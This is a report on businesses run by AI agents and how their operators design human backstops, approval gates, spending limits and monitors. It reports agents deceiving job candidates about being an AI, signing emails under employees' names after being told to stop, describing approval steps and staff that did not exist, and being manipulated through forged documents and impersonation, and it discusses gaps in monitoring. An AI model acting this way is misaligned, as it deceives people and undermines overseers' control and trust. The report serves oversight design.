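# Safeguards for businesses run by AI: human backstops, protection of staff and limits on relying on AI judgement

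## What AI-run businesses are and what their safeguards promise

In an AI-run business, an AI agent makes the day-to-day management decisions, even if people do all the physical work. An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini, that uses tools such as email, a payment card and a phone line to pursue a goal over many steps. A shop is AI-run if the agent picks the supplier, sends the email, pays the bill and tells the staff where to put the boxes, all without needing a person to step in for these decisions to take effect. A shop is not AI-run if the shopkeeper only uses a chatbot to draft supplier emails.

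Few AI-run businesses have much public documentation. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, opened the two best documented ones in April 2026: a gift shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. In both, an AI agent manages the people who work behind the counter. If the agent makes a serious mistake, those workers need someone else to correct it.

Someone who owns and runs a corner shop has three roles. They make the decisions, such as what to stock and who works on Saturday. They employ the staff, so they owe them wages and legal protection. They are also legally responsible for the business, so the landlord, the tax office or a customer who slips on a wet floor knows whom to pursue. In an AI-run business, these roles are split. The AI agent makes most of the decisions, but people and companies keep the other two roles because software cannot owe wages or be sued. The operator is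 the organisation that deploys the agent, owns the business and is legally responsible for it. The legal employer is whoever owes the staff their wages and protections, no matter who gives them instructions. The operator and legal employer are often the same company, but they need not be.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told USA Today that the AI agent running the San Francisco shop has "full autonomy" apart from the lease, which the company had to sign itself, as Moneywise relayed. The agent told Sherwood News that it draws no salary and that Andon Labs Inc. owns the shop outright.

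Press accounts tend to overstate how much of a business the AI runs. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* says the agent has authority over every meaningful decision, but Moneywise reported that Andon Labs' operations team still approves significant purchases. One of the clerks told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI that holds a checklist. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) repeats the remark. "AI-run" is best read as meaning that the AI makes the routine decisions, with the exceptions still to be listed.

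### From an office fridge to a shop and a café

Andon Labs got into running shops through its work testing AI models. The company was founded in 2023, and its main customers are AI laboratories that want to know how well their models work on their own, according to AI Engineer's short profile *Andon Labs*. One of its tests, Vending-Bench, has a language model run a simulated vending machine business. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Andon Labs tried the same thing with real snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office and called it Project Vend.

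The shop in Project Vend was a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Anthropic ran it with an agent nicknamed Claudius, an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7, which chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and dealt with customers over Slack. Under the standing instructions, which Anthropic published in part, the agent was to generate profits, would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and could hire "kind humans at Andon Labs" for physical tasks at an hourly fee.

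Besides restocking, people stood between Claudius and every supplier. Its email tool could not send real email, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without making this plain to the agent. Claudius also had no staff under it. The worst it could do was lose a modest sum and confuse some Anthropic employees.

Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discount codes to anyone who pressed for them, and for a time told customers to send money to an account that did not exist. On 31 March 2025 it described a conversation with Sarah, a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next day it said it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic admitted that it did not know what had triggered the episode or how Claudius had recovered. The company concluded that it would not hire Claudius, but that AI middle managers were "plausibly on the horizon" because better tools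 and models could fix many of the failures. In a second phase, Anthropic added some of those tools, including customer-tracking software, and a second agent to act as chief executive. According to Slashdot, Wall Street Journal reporters later persuaded an AI running a vending machine, with hardware and software handled by Andon Labs, to give away its entire stock.

Andon Market, the San Francisco shop, had much less protection from real commercial risk. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in the Cow Hollow district at $7,500 a month and gave an agent named Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). blooloop's *Andon Market* reports that Luna also got a phone number, email, internet access and a view through the security cameras. Andon Labs told Luna to do whatever it wanted with the space and turn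 a profit. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* dates the company's launch post to 9 April 2026.

Luna found painters on Yelp, briefed them by phone and paid them when they finished. It also found a contractor for the shelves, posted job advertisements, interviewed candidates by phone and chose the staff. It failed to schedule anyone for opening day, SFist (2026) reported. Andon Labs signed the lease and obtained the permits, and its team handles personnel matters, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The employees greet customers and restock the shelves.

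Andon Labs carries the risk, as the lease alone shows. Three years of rent come to $270,000. Luna's whole $100,000 budget would cover a little over thirteen months of that, and Andon Labs owes the rest however well or badly the shop does. The shop had lost about $13,000 by the time of Bloomberg's report in April, and in September an SFGate reporter saw on the shop's own monitors that the budget was down to $60,000. Nobody at the company seems surprised. Luna had forecast a profit within three months, but the founders said in KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* that they thought that unlikely.

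Andon Café opened in Stockholm's Vasastan neighbourhood in mid-April 2026. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and handles nearly everything except making and serving the coffee, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026). PC Gamer reported that Mona secured permits, arranged the utilities and signed up bakeries. In San Francisco, Andon Labs got the permits itself. Mona then ordered far too much bread on some days and none on others. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) cites Andon Labs' own account that Mona bought 120 eggs for the café, which has no stove. In its first weeks the café took in a little over $5,700, and less than $5,000 of its starting budget remained.

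In September 2026 Andon Labs offered outsiders access to Pion, the platform that runs these businesses, through a waiting list. The vending machines, the shop, the café and some radio stations already run on it, and the company says all of them still lose money, according to the Russian-language report *Теперь ИИ-агентам доверили самим вести бизнес* (2026). Pion users can intervene at any level or just set a general direction and leave the rest to the agents.

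### What Andon Labs promised its staff

*We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Andon Labs' launch post for Andon Market, describes the shop as a controlled experiment in which the human workers under Luna "are not at risk". The post promises that everyone there is "formally employed by Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay, fair wages, and full legal protections". In the wording that blooloop preserves, it adds, "No one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone. For now." In the next sentence, Andon Labs says it expects that, as it goes further, people will drop out of the loop and such guarantees will become "intractable".

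Three safeguards sit inside that short passage, and they need different things to work.

- **Ability to intervene.** People can correct or stop the agent, or do its work themselves. This takes authority, information, access and time, and people who have all of these form a human backstop. Andon Labs only implies this one: a forecast that humans will drop out of the loop presupposes that they are in it today.
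- **Employment and pay.** A real company owes the wages and pays them, whatever the agent does. This takes a contract and money in the bank.
- **Limits on reliance.** The agent's judgement never settles anyone's livelihood by itself. This takes a person who looks at the evidence and could come to a different answer.

Protecting staff pay, giving humans the power to intervene and having them review the AI's judgement are separate safeguards, and one can fail while another works. When the AI agent Luna cancels a shift, people at Andon Labs sort out the pay, according to bzh.life. Suppose Luna cancels a clerk's Saturday shift and nobody at the company is on duty to reverse it. The clerk still gets paid, but nobody could intervene. Suppose instead that someone on duty has the power to reverse the decision but approves it because Luna's stated reason sounds sensible. That person could have intervened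 but relied on the agent's judgement. Or suppose the person checks, disagrees and restores the shift, but the clerk goes unpaid because Luna has already spent the wage money, even though intervention and review both worked.

"Guaranteed pay" covers wages for as long as the employment lasts, so it should not reassure anyone about keeping the job. It leaves open who decides when the employment ends, a question that arose in practice in August 2026, when Luna decided to dismiss an employee. Whether the pledge offers any protection against dismissal depends on the word "alone", and so on what the people around Luna do before its decision takes effect.

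The pledge is also limited in scope. Andon Labs wrote it about people working at Andon Market. It probably doesn't cover the painters and builders Luna hired, because it is a promise about formal employees and the company describes them as gig workers. It also doesn't bind customers who bring a business onto Pion, who become operators with their own staff to protect.

Andon Labs qualifies its guarantee with "For now". Few employers say that a guarantee may expire, and the company deserves some credit for its candour. The qualification is consistent with what the company believes. Its profile on the website of its investor Y Combinator, *Andon Labs*, opens with the claim that "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage", and describes the goal as autonomous organisations without such humans. The profile lists a team of eight, who have a shop, a café, vending machines and radio stations to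 watch. With so few people, human oversight may well fail earlier than the company forecasts. But the forecast groups together safeguards that could fail separately. If people can no longer follow what an agent decides, they will be less able to intervene or review its decisions, but an employer can still owe and pay wages.

### What kind of evidence there is

Andon Labs runs both the shop and the café. It holds the logs and chooses which of them to publish, so outsiders cannot know what it leaves out. It also usually gives the first account of an incident, which news outlets then repeat, so a dozen articles about Luna can amount to one source. The company does publish failures. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) set out to present safety incidents and model misbehaviour from earlier deployments, and the launch post for the shop disclosed that Luna had not told some job candidates it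 was an AI when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring.

Reporters' visits to the store provide a partial check. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a store lead, Felix Johnson, greeting customers and looking after the shelves. SFGate's reporter found the shop empty on a sunny weekday afternoon. An employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". These visits are good evidence of what the work feels like, but a customer cannot see whether anyone at Andon Labs reads Luna's messages before they reach the staff.

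OECD's *AI-Managed Café in Stockholm Raises Labor and Ethical Concerns* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, should carry almost no weight as independent evidence of harm. An AI wrote its summary, and the entry contradicts itself. The summary describes concerns about labour rights with no direct harm so far, but according to the note explaining the classification, the system directly caused violations.

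Even simple facts about Andon Market need dates. Observer in May and Fortune (2026) in June both counted two employees. In September IEEE Spectrum described a clerk with "coworkers", in the plural, and one person had lost their job in between. SFist in April and The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* in August both named Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the model behind Luna. But an operator can change the model and keep the name, so a finding about "Luna" in one month may not apply to the next.

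### Research or publicity

The founders present the shop as a safety test. Axel Backlund, the other co-founder, told Observer that AI is measured too little, and the company says it does not want to build a retail chain. It believes that AI-run businesses are coming regardless and would rather run them first, watching every interaction, to find out how much autonomy an AI can responsibly have. On this view, the shop can lose money and still be useful. Petersson says he aims to automate every part of the organisation, and any failures show how far off full automation is. *On Running a Real Business*, a post published in Luna's name on the shop's thirteenth day, similarly argues that a simulation would have lacked the real lease, the real employees and the vendors who stop replying. The point about simulations is fair, but an agent's account of why its own business matters is weak evidence.

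In *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, however, Barmann (2026) could see no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing for the start-up, and he conceded that his article was helping with that. SFGate's reporter argued that the experiment could not give a proper result if the shop sells nothing that people want, costs more in computing than it takes in, and needs humans to "rubber stamp" its decisions. Andon Labs also has a commercial interest in the subject. In an essay on the company's website, a co-founder argues that people will pay to have AI's safety problems solved once they start to feel them. A shop that makes those problems visible is good advertising for a company that works on solving them.

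The critics are mostly right that the shop is a poor test of whether an AI can run a shop profitably. There is only one, with no human-run shop on the same street and budget to compare it with, and some customers come because they have read about it. The shop is more useful for showing how an AI can fail. One well-recorded case of an agent hiding from a job applicant that it is an AI proves that this can happen, though not how often. Odd failures also make good headlines, so research and publicity will often lead the company to publish the same things. Andon Labs has the same obligations to its staff, including paying their wages, whether it runs the shop for research or publicity.

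The business also affects people who never agreed to take part. *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*, Random Chaos' brief digest of Willison's post, reports that Mona applied to the Swedish police for outdoor seating with an invented sketch of a street it had never seen. The digest is a thin source, but its objection is serious. Suppliers and officials spend their own time fixing the agent's mistakes, and a pledge to employees does not protect them.

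## Choosing which decisions need a person's approval

The people behind an AI-run business cannot check everything its agent does. By its own account in *On Running a Real Business*, Luna, an AI agent that runs a shop, makes dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. In one week it approved orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, deals to sell artists' work on consignment, and changes to the staff schedule, all without a person's prior approval. Anyone who had to approve every decision would in effect be running the shop. So the operator has to choose which decisions need a person's approval, and then build a control that blocks them until a person gives it.

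Public accounts differ on which decisions at Andon Labs need a person's approval. In Sherwood News' *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*, Luna named an Andon Labs employee, Leah Stamm, who handles some approvals, and described a board that approves large capital spending, opening hours and policy changes. Moneywise's *‘It feels dystopian’* also reports that significant purchases need approval, but neither account gives a figure for "large" or "significant". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, instead reported that Petersson told a conference of chief operating officers that the agents run businesses without a single human decision-maker. The accounts that include approvals are more believable. Luna is an unreliable source (in the same interview it called itself the shop's owner and then said that Andon Labs owns it), but Andon Labs' *Safety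 Report* (2025) also describes a plan to keep a human in the loop for high-stakes actions.

### Sorting decisions by what a mistake could cost

The operator starts by listing everything the agent can do, and the quickest way is to go through its tools. Luna's include a bank account, purchasing and inventory software, email, Slack, a phone system, the shop's website and social media, and hiring and scheduling. One tool usually covers several decisions. Replying to a customer, approaching a new supplier and writing to a licensing office all go through email, and a mistake in each does a different kind of damage. The list should also include actions the agent could take that nobody planned for, such as giving out store credit.

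The operator then asks four questions about each decision.

- How much could a mistake lose? The worst plausible case matters more than the usual one, and small losses add up. Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier of disposables in 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. Any one of those orders would have looked harmless.
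- Can anyone undo it? A shop can often send candles back. It cannot unsend an email.
- Who bears the harm? Andon Labs chose to risk its own money. The supplier who gets several emails headed "EMERGENCY" because Mona ordered the wrong thing did not choose anything, which is why Willison argues that a human should check outbound actions that affect other people.
- Does the law, or the other party, require a human signature? The San Francisco lease did. But an operator should not count on such requirements to stop an agent. BankID, the electronic identity that Swedes use to sign in to official services, would have been an obstacle for Mona, and the police's online service for outdoor seating permits did not ask for it.

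The operator should set the level of control by the worst of the four answers. If the operator averaged them, an email that costs little but does lasting damage to a stranger would be rated a moderate risk and sent unchecked.

| Level | What happens | Decisions it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Act alone | The action takes effect and goes into the log | Reordering a product that sells, within a set quantity |
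| Act and report | The action takes effect and a named person gets a notice in time to undo it | Trying a new product that the supplier will take back; changing a price within a set range |
| Approval gate | Nothing happens until a named person accepts | Using a new supplier; writing to a public authority; selling below cost |
| People only | The agent has no tool for it | Signing a lease; moving wage money; changing who may instruct the agent |

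Decisions about staff need stricter treatment than their price would suggest, and have procedures of their own.

"Act and report" is the easiest level to get wrong, because it only protects people if the report arrives while someone can still undo the action. If an agent orders bread at midnight and a person reads the report at nine, the bakery has already baked the bread, so in practice the agent acted alone.

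### Putting the limit where the agent cannot change it

A language model cannot move money by itself. It writes a request, such as "pay this supplier $400", and ordinary software carries it out. An operator can therefore put a spending limit in the prompt (the standing instructions that the model reads along with everything else), in the payment software or with the card issuer. In the prompt, the limit is only one of several influences on what the model requests, along with a customer's pleading, a long conversation and the model's own plans. A $300 limit set in the payment software or by the card issuer blocks the $400 payment regardless of what led the model to request it.

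Agents often ignore instructions. Andon Labs lists giving discounts against explicit instructions as one of the two common mistakes its vending agents made to please customers. Anthropic reported that in the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius announced that it would get rid of discount codes but was offering them again within days. Mona signed emails to the alcohol licensing department with an Andon Labs employee's name, reasoning that officials answer humans faster. After people at the company told it to stop, it did the same thing with another colleague's name.

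Built-in limits have a better record. In the second phase described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claudius got a web browser to compare prices but no way to pay, so it had to go to a human for every purchase. A similar final step on Andon Labs' machines once stopped an agent from reselling Apple MacBooks at $5 each.

Instructions are still worth writing. Anthropic found that one of its most effective changes was making Claudius follow a procedure in which it checked prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. This reduced the number of bad offers, and a hard limit is meant to catch those that remain.

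Card limits are the simplest means of enforcement. A limit per purchase needs a daily or weekly limit as well, or ten small orders will go through where one large order would be blocked. With a list of approved suppliers, the agent can reorder freely from firms a person has already checked, while any new supplier needs a person's approval. Luna once tried to hire a painter based in Afghanistan to paint the storefront, The Next Web reported, and anyone glancing at a new-supplier request would have noticed the location. Email software can hold a message in the outbox until a person releases it. The operator can also keep its money in separate accounts, with only a week or two of spending in the one the agent can reach, so that the maximum loss is known even if every other limit fails.

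Recurring orders need an expiry date, because approving a subscription once also approves every later delivery. Luna kept reordering bottled water until Stamm asked whether the shop needed it. Luna then cancelled the order and offered tap water.

Limiting one way of losing money also tends to push losses into others. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic put an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, in charge of Claudius. Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled in number and store credits doubled, and both cost the business all of the revenue from a sale. At the café, staff say that Mona has asked them to pay business expenses with their own credit cards, according to Happy Mag. A limit on the company's card doesn't prevent this, so the operator has to tell staff that they may refuse and why.

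Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive, was a poor substitute for a human approver. It turned down over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic pointed out that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same blind spots. Particle News' *Anthropic’s AI Vending Test Exposes Real-World Weaknesses to Social Engineering*, an aggregator's summary, credits Seymour Cash with returning the business to profit, but Anthropic thought the business might have made money in spite of Seymour Cash. Anthropic had the sales data, so its view deserves more weight.

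An operator also cannot find out which approval gates exist by asking the agent. When an Andon Labs employee asked a vending agent running on GPT-5 how it used Amazon, it described a nonexistent script that filled the cart and then stopped at the order button, so that a human click kept card use "under Finance oversight". Another agent, on a smaller OpenAI model, told someone from Andon Labs that at least two members of its pricing team reviewed every price change. It gave four names when he asked who they were, though it had no pricing team. Someone has to check the settings and try to make a forbidden payment.

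### Documented mistakes and the gates that fit them

No spending limit would have prevented the largest loss in Andon Labs' safety report, because the agent was selling. During a "Happy Hour" promotion, a vending agent on Claude Sonnet 4 offered a customer $50 of store credit for $1. A second customer asked for a thousand of these. The agent first misread this as $1,000 of credit for $1,000, which would have been harmless, but he told it to do the maths correctly. It then agreed to $50,000 of credit for $1,000 and let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Andon Labs put the loss at $49,000, when all seven of its machines together had sold a little over $14,000 of goods.

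A rule in the checkout software would have caught this by blocking any sale of credit below face value unless a reviewer approved it. A shop might run a promotion at ten per cent off a few times a year, so approving exceptions would take a reviewer perhaps a minute a month. This control takes the least work of any in this section relative to what it prevents.

The same promotion produced the $1 Tesla Cybertruck. The agent had priced everything at $1, including special orders, and when a customer asked whether a Cybertruck was on the menu, it said yes and added the truck to his bill. It later estimated that the Happy Hour orders would have cost about $493,000 to fill and brought in $40. Requiring approval for purchases would have prevented the truck from being bought, but only after the agent had promised it to the customer. The control therefore has to apply before the agent quotes a price.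 The agent should not quote for a special order until it has recorded a supplier's price, and it should need approval to go below that price. Customers would wait longer for an answer. In this case, a question about the promotion's finances led the agent to ask Andon Labs for guidance, and it cancelled the orders. Office workers who had been teasing a vending machine will accept a cancellation, but members of the public with a written offer may not.

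A human reviewer stopped a vending agent's email to MIT. A customer posing as a buyer with a million dollars had asked the agent to find new language-processing algorithms, and it drafted a licensing enquiry to the university's computer science laboratory on behalf of "a B2B services company". Reviewing every outgoing email would take a lot of staff time in a shop that writes to suppliers all day, but a narrower check on first messages to new recipients would also have caught this one. A person should always approve anything sent to a public authority, whether by email or online form. That rule would have held for review Mona's emails under borrowed names and the invented street sketch it submitted through the police's online service. A café rarely deals with the authorities, so these reviews would take a few minutes in most weeks.

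Luna's order of 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom probably didn't need a person's approval. The covers are cheap, and Luna put the surplus 999 on the shop floor. A spending threshold low enough to catch the order would also catch nearly everything else the shop buys. If the software tracks how fast the shop uses supplies, a rule that flags any order above a few months' use would catch this one without a reviewer. Otherwise, "act and report" is enough.

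Mona's orders of 120 eggs and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes were cheap too, and for orders like these the choice of reviewer matters more than the threshold. When the baristas pointed out that they had no stove, Mona suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, and the baristas had to explain that the eggs would probably explode. The canned tomatoes were meant for sandwiches, in place of fresh ones that kept spoiling. An accountant approving purchases from San Francisco could easily have passed both orders, since cafés do buy eggs and tomatoes, but a barista would have stopped them in seconds. The first order of any new ingredient should therefore go to someone who works in the kitchen and has the authority to refuse it, which takes a minute or so per item.

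Some of the café's other purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves, may have a different cause. In AP's *The barista is human* (2026), Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the ordering problems on the model's limited context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Once an old order drops out of that window, Mona can no longer take it into account. A reviewer who sees only the new request can't tell that it repeats an earlier one either, so the approval screen has to show current stock and outstanding orders. Software can also block obvious duplicates before they reach a person.

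Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and made up for it with expensive emergency deliveries, one of which arrived at five in the morning and brought a barista in on his day off. Requiring a person's approval would not have helped, because an approval step can only stop an action, and it would have made these orders even later. Standing orders that go out unless someone changes them would work better.

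The café's worst losses were rarely financial. It wasted $106 on delivery fees, about 0.5 per cent of its starting budget of just over $21,000, and AP reported that much of that budget went on one-time set-up costs. A money threshold can also miss serious problems. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to sign a $260 contract with an Anthropic engineer to fix the January price of 400 pounds of onions, until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. A person should approve any contract outside the ordinary buying and selling of stock, whatever its value.

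### Who may give the agent orders

All these limits depend on the agent, or the software around it, correctly identifying who is entitled to lift them. Customers have confused agents about this. One of Andon Labs' vending agents set up a board of directors on its own initiative and appointed a trusted customer as chairman. In the second phase of Project Vend, Claudius asked Anthropic's staff to vote on a name for the new chief executive agent. An employee called Mihir proposed "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it, and then suggested changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive, and the people overseeing the project had to take the position back.

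The $5 MacBooks resulted from a simpler flaw. Andon Labs' Slack integration gave the agent only users' display names, so when someone made a profile identical to an employee's, the agent couldn't tell the two apart. A more capable model would have had the same problem, because the information was missing.

Attempts to manipulate AI agents with forged documents have had mixed results. Before its June conference, Fortune had about 25 editors and reporters test Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was buying supplies for the attendees. One editor used Claude to produce a letter on hotel letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat a request as officially sanctioned. Vendo refused. At the Wall Street Journal, fabricated PDFs and fake board minutes persuaded Claudius to suspend profit-making and sideline its AI supervisor, according to Particle News. The Fortune test came later,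 but it is weak evidence of progress because it involved only one letter, in a session where staff were also asking for firearms and marijuana. Vendo may have refused because of the request itself, without judging whether the letter was genuine.

An operator should not rest its security on an agent's eye for forgeries. It is safer to make authority depend on the channel a message comes through and to ignore what the message claims about its sender. That takes a few steps:

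1. The operator writes a list of the people who may instruct the agent and what each may change. The agent can read the list but has no tool to edit it.
2. The messaging software attaches each sender's account number, which another user cannot copy, and checks it against the list.
3. The agent treats everything else, including customers' messages, emails and attachments, as information or as a request. A letter saying that the board has approved something is then only a claim that the board has approved something.
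4. For orders with high stakes, such as raising a spending limit, the named person logs in to the payment system and makes the change there. No message to the agent can do it.

The first step matters more than it might seem for Andon Market, because Luna already takes its difficult questions to people it calls "the Board", and a customer could claim to be a member of that existing group.

Identity checks will sometimes fail, as they did with the copied Slack profile. The purchase gate caught what they missed, which is a good reason to have both.

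### The price of a lower threshold

In an invented example, a shop's agent makes 40 decisions a day that involve money, and one in twenty is a mistake.

| Value of the decision | Decisions a day | Average loss per mistake | Expected loss a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50 | 24 | $15 | $18 |
| $50 to $300 | 12 | $80 | $48 |
| Over $300 | 4 | $500 | $100 |

A shop owner is choosing between requiring a person's approval for every decision over $300 and requiring it for every decision of $50 or more. The expected loss is the number of decisions times the chance of a mistake times the average loss per mistake. A reviewer costs $40 an hour, spends four minutes on each decision and catches four out of five mistakes.

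| Threshold | Reviews a day | Reviewer's time | Cost of review | Loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 4 | 16 minutes | $11 | $80 | $69 |
| $50 | 16 | 64 minutes | $43 | $118 | $76 |

The lower threshold gains about $6 a day more than the higher one, but takes an extra 48 minutes of someone's attention. This advantage could easily be reversed. If the reviewer gets careless with sixteen requests a day and catches only three mistakes in five, the loss avoided falls to $89 and the net gain to $46, well below the gain from four careful reviews. If a better model makes only one mistake in fifty, the $300 threshold gains about $21 a day and the $50 threshold about $5, so the threshold should rise as the agent improves.

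The general rule is that a review pays for itself when

chance of a mistake × chance of catching it × loss if it goes through > cost of the review.

With the original figures, a review costs $2.67 and the two chances multiply to 0.04, so it pays to review any decision where a mistake would lose more than about $67. An operator can substitute its own figures after a few weeks of keeping logs. But the calculation counts only the operator's money, so a false statement to a licensing office, which costs the shop nothing at the time, would never reach the threshold.

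### Few gates or many

The obvious argument for requiring few approvals is speed. Luna reconciles stock and writes to suppliers at night, so an approval requirement makes it wait until someone wakes up. Delays also matter for businesses with daily deadlines, such as bakeries. Vendo lost track of several orders for the Fortune conference, recorded items as bought when it had not bought them, and then ordered everything the night before. The supplies arrived just in time, but a strict daily spending limit could have blocked those last-minute orders.

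An approval step can also make an agent behave worse if nobody responds. Andon Labs handles refunds by hand, and one evening its team was slow to respond while customers were asking for their money. After a little over thirty minutes, the vending business's AI chief executive had filled its reasoning with pages of capital letters about a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and created a pile of meaningless notes and tasks. Any approval step needs a stated response time, a second person to ask, and a default for when neither person answers. The default should usually be to hold the action and tell the customer when to expect a reply.

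Andon Labs has a further reason to limit which decisions need approval. It runs these businesses to learn what agents do, and it would learn little about how an agent sets prices if the agent asked about every one. According to Luna, Stamm told it early on to do the analysis and make the call instead of deferring everything. But much of this information survives an approval requirement, because an approval step still records what the agent tried to do. Andon Labs could publish the full text of the MIT email even though it was never sent. The company does lose the reply, but wanting to see how a stranger responds is a poor reason to bother them.

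One reason to require approval for many kinds of decisions is that nobody can list the mistakes in advance. Andon Labs conceded that foresight would have prevented the Slack impersonation, but said it keeps a human at the final step of high-stakes actions because it is hard to find every flaw before deployment. The other reason is to protect outsiders. Applying Willison's rule to every email would overwhelm a small team, but some outsiders need the protection more than others. A private supplier can at least charge for the trouble or drop a bad customer, while a police permit office can do neither, so the case for a human check is stronger when the AI contacts the permit office.

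A new business should therefore start with many approval gates and remove them one type of decision at a time. Contact with authorities, unusual contracts and sales below cost should keep their gates, because they are rare and mistakes in them can be serious. For the rest, the operator can use the log of approvals to judge when a gate is no longer needed, but this takes a long record. If reviewers find no mistakes in a run of decisions, a standard rule of thumb puts the highest plausible error rate at about three divided by the number of decisions. Sixty orders without a mistake are still compatible with one bad order in twenty, the rate in the invented shop. The count restarts if the operator changes the model behind the agent.

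## Monitoring the AI and knowing when to step in

When an operator removes an approval gate, the decisions it covered take effect before anyone has looked at them. Monitors then have to notice the bad ones early enough for someone to do something about them. Monitors are people or programs that read the agent's messages and actions and raise an alert.

### How Andon Labs watched its vending machines

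The fullest first-hand account of monitoring an AI-run business is Andon Labs' safety report from August 2025, when the company had seven vending machines. The report describes three layers.

In the first, people read Slack. With so few machines, staff could follow almost every conversation between an agent and a customer. People who know the customers and the stock are good at spotting a silly price or a promise that nobody can keep. But Slack shows only the agent's public work, and leaves out the model's written reasoning, its tool calls (requests that software carries out, such as a web search) and its exchanges with other agents. The company found that people could not keep up with all of this extra material. They mostly didn't read it, though it included some of the strangest behavior, because the agents were wordier and less professional with each other than with customers.

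The second layer is a set of oversight models, language models that run alongside the agents and report clear misbehaviour or obviously harmful content in real time. To save money, each one gets only a short window of messages. The windows overlap so that a cut doesn't separate related messages. This layer can catch anything that looks wrong without further context, such as an abusive reply, but it often cannot check whether a statement is true. If an agent falsely tells a customer that his order went out on Tuesday, the message that disproves it may be hundreds of messages earlier.

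For the third layer, Andon Labs periodically exports the agents' history in long, overlapping chunks. A reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, then searches them for signs of misbehaviour. A long chunk can contain both a promise and the later failure to keep it, but the customer may have given up by the time the analysis runs.

The three layers together catch obvious problems quickly and subtle ones slowly, but they could still miss a problem that builds up over several days and needs action within the week. Andon Labs does not report how many incidents each layer caught, so outsiders cannot tell which layers were worthwhile.

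### The checker at Andon Market

In the passage Observer quotes from its launch post for the San Francisco shop, Andon Labs promises "monitoring every interaction, analyzing the traces", but does not explain how. News Anyway reports that a guardrail system continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its standing instructions, or system prompt, and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule, after which staff can intervene through Slack. News Anyway names no source, and Andon Labs does not seem to have published its own description. The account is unconfirmed but plausible, since such a checker would be a natural development of the 2025 oversight models.

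If the account is right, the checker can miss violations of rules that Luna wrote, because it compares Luna's actions with the operator's rules. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* reports that Luna wrote the employee handbook, which then "disappeared" from its memory. For months Luna did not apply the attendance policy, and Alex Goryachev points out that the manager letting late arrivals pass had written that policy itself. Nobody else was responsible for remembering it. Unless someone had copied the handbook into the system prompt, the checker had nothing to compare the late arrivals with.

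Luna's own requests for help do not fill this gap. In *On Running a Real Business*, Luna says it turns to "the Board" when a tool breaks, when it lacks a capability or when it is unsure about strategy. It reported a broken checkout tool immediately. But a forgotten rule, unlike a broken tool, produces no error message, so Luna had no reason to ask for help.

### Noticing what did not happen

A monitor can object to a bad message because it is in the record, but when an agent forgets a rule, the record contains either nothing or something that looks harmless. In July 2026 an employee told Luna that they would be half an hour late, then went silent and opened the shop 91 minutes late. Luna had replied "no stress, get here safe", and it logged the event as "no issue", according to News Anyway. Luna would look considerate to a monitor that read only that exchange. To object, the monitor would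 need to know the shop's scheduled and actual opening times and the handbook's rules on lateness.

A somewhat longer monitoring window would not solve this, because Luna's attendance policy counted late arrivals over 30 days. An agent that produces 2,000 messages a day produces 60,000 in that time, so three late arrivals would almost never fall within the same short window.

The operator can avoid the problem by keeping a record, outside the agent's memory, of what should happen and by when. Ordinary software can then check for anything that hasn't happened on time and raise an alert, as it would for a bad event.

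| What should happen | Record to check | When to raise an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is on the rota for every shift | The rota | A gap remains at noon the day before |
| The shop opens on time | Burglar alarm log, first sale | 15 minutes after opening time |
| The wholesale order goes out | Supplier's confirmation | Two hours before the supplier's deadline |
| The agent has bought what it lists as bought | Card statement, delivery note | No matching payment after a day |
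| Someone checks that each policy is in use | Signed review, with the staff or stock records | The monthly review date passes |

The alert has to come while there is still time to act. When Luna forgot to put anyone on the rota for opening day, it contacted its new employees and got one to come in at the last minute, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). A rota check at noon the day before would have spared that person the rush, and a warning before the wholesaler's deadline would have done the same for Mona's baristas.

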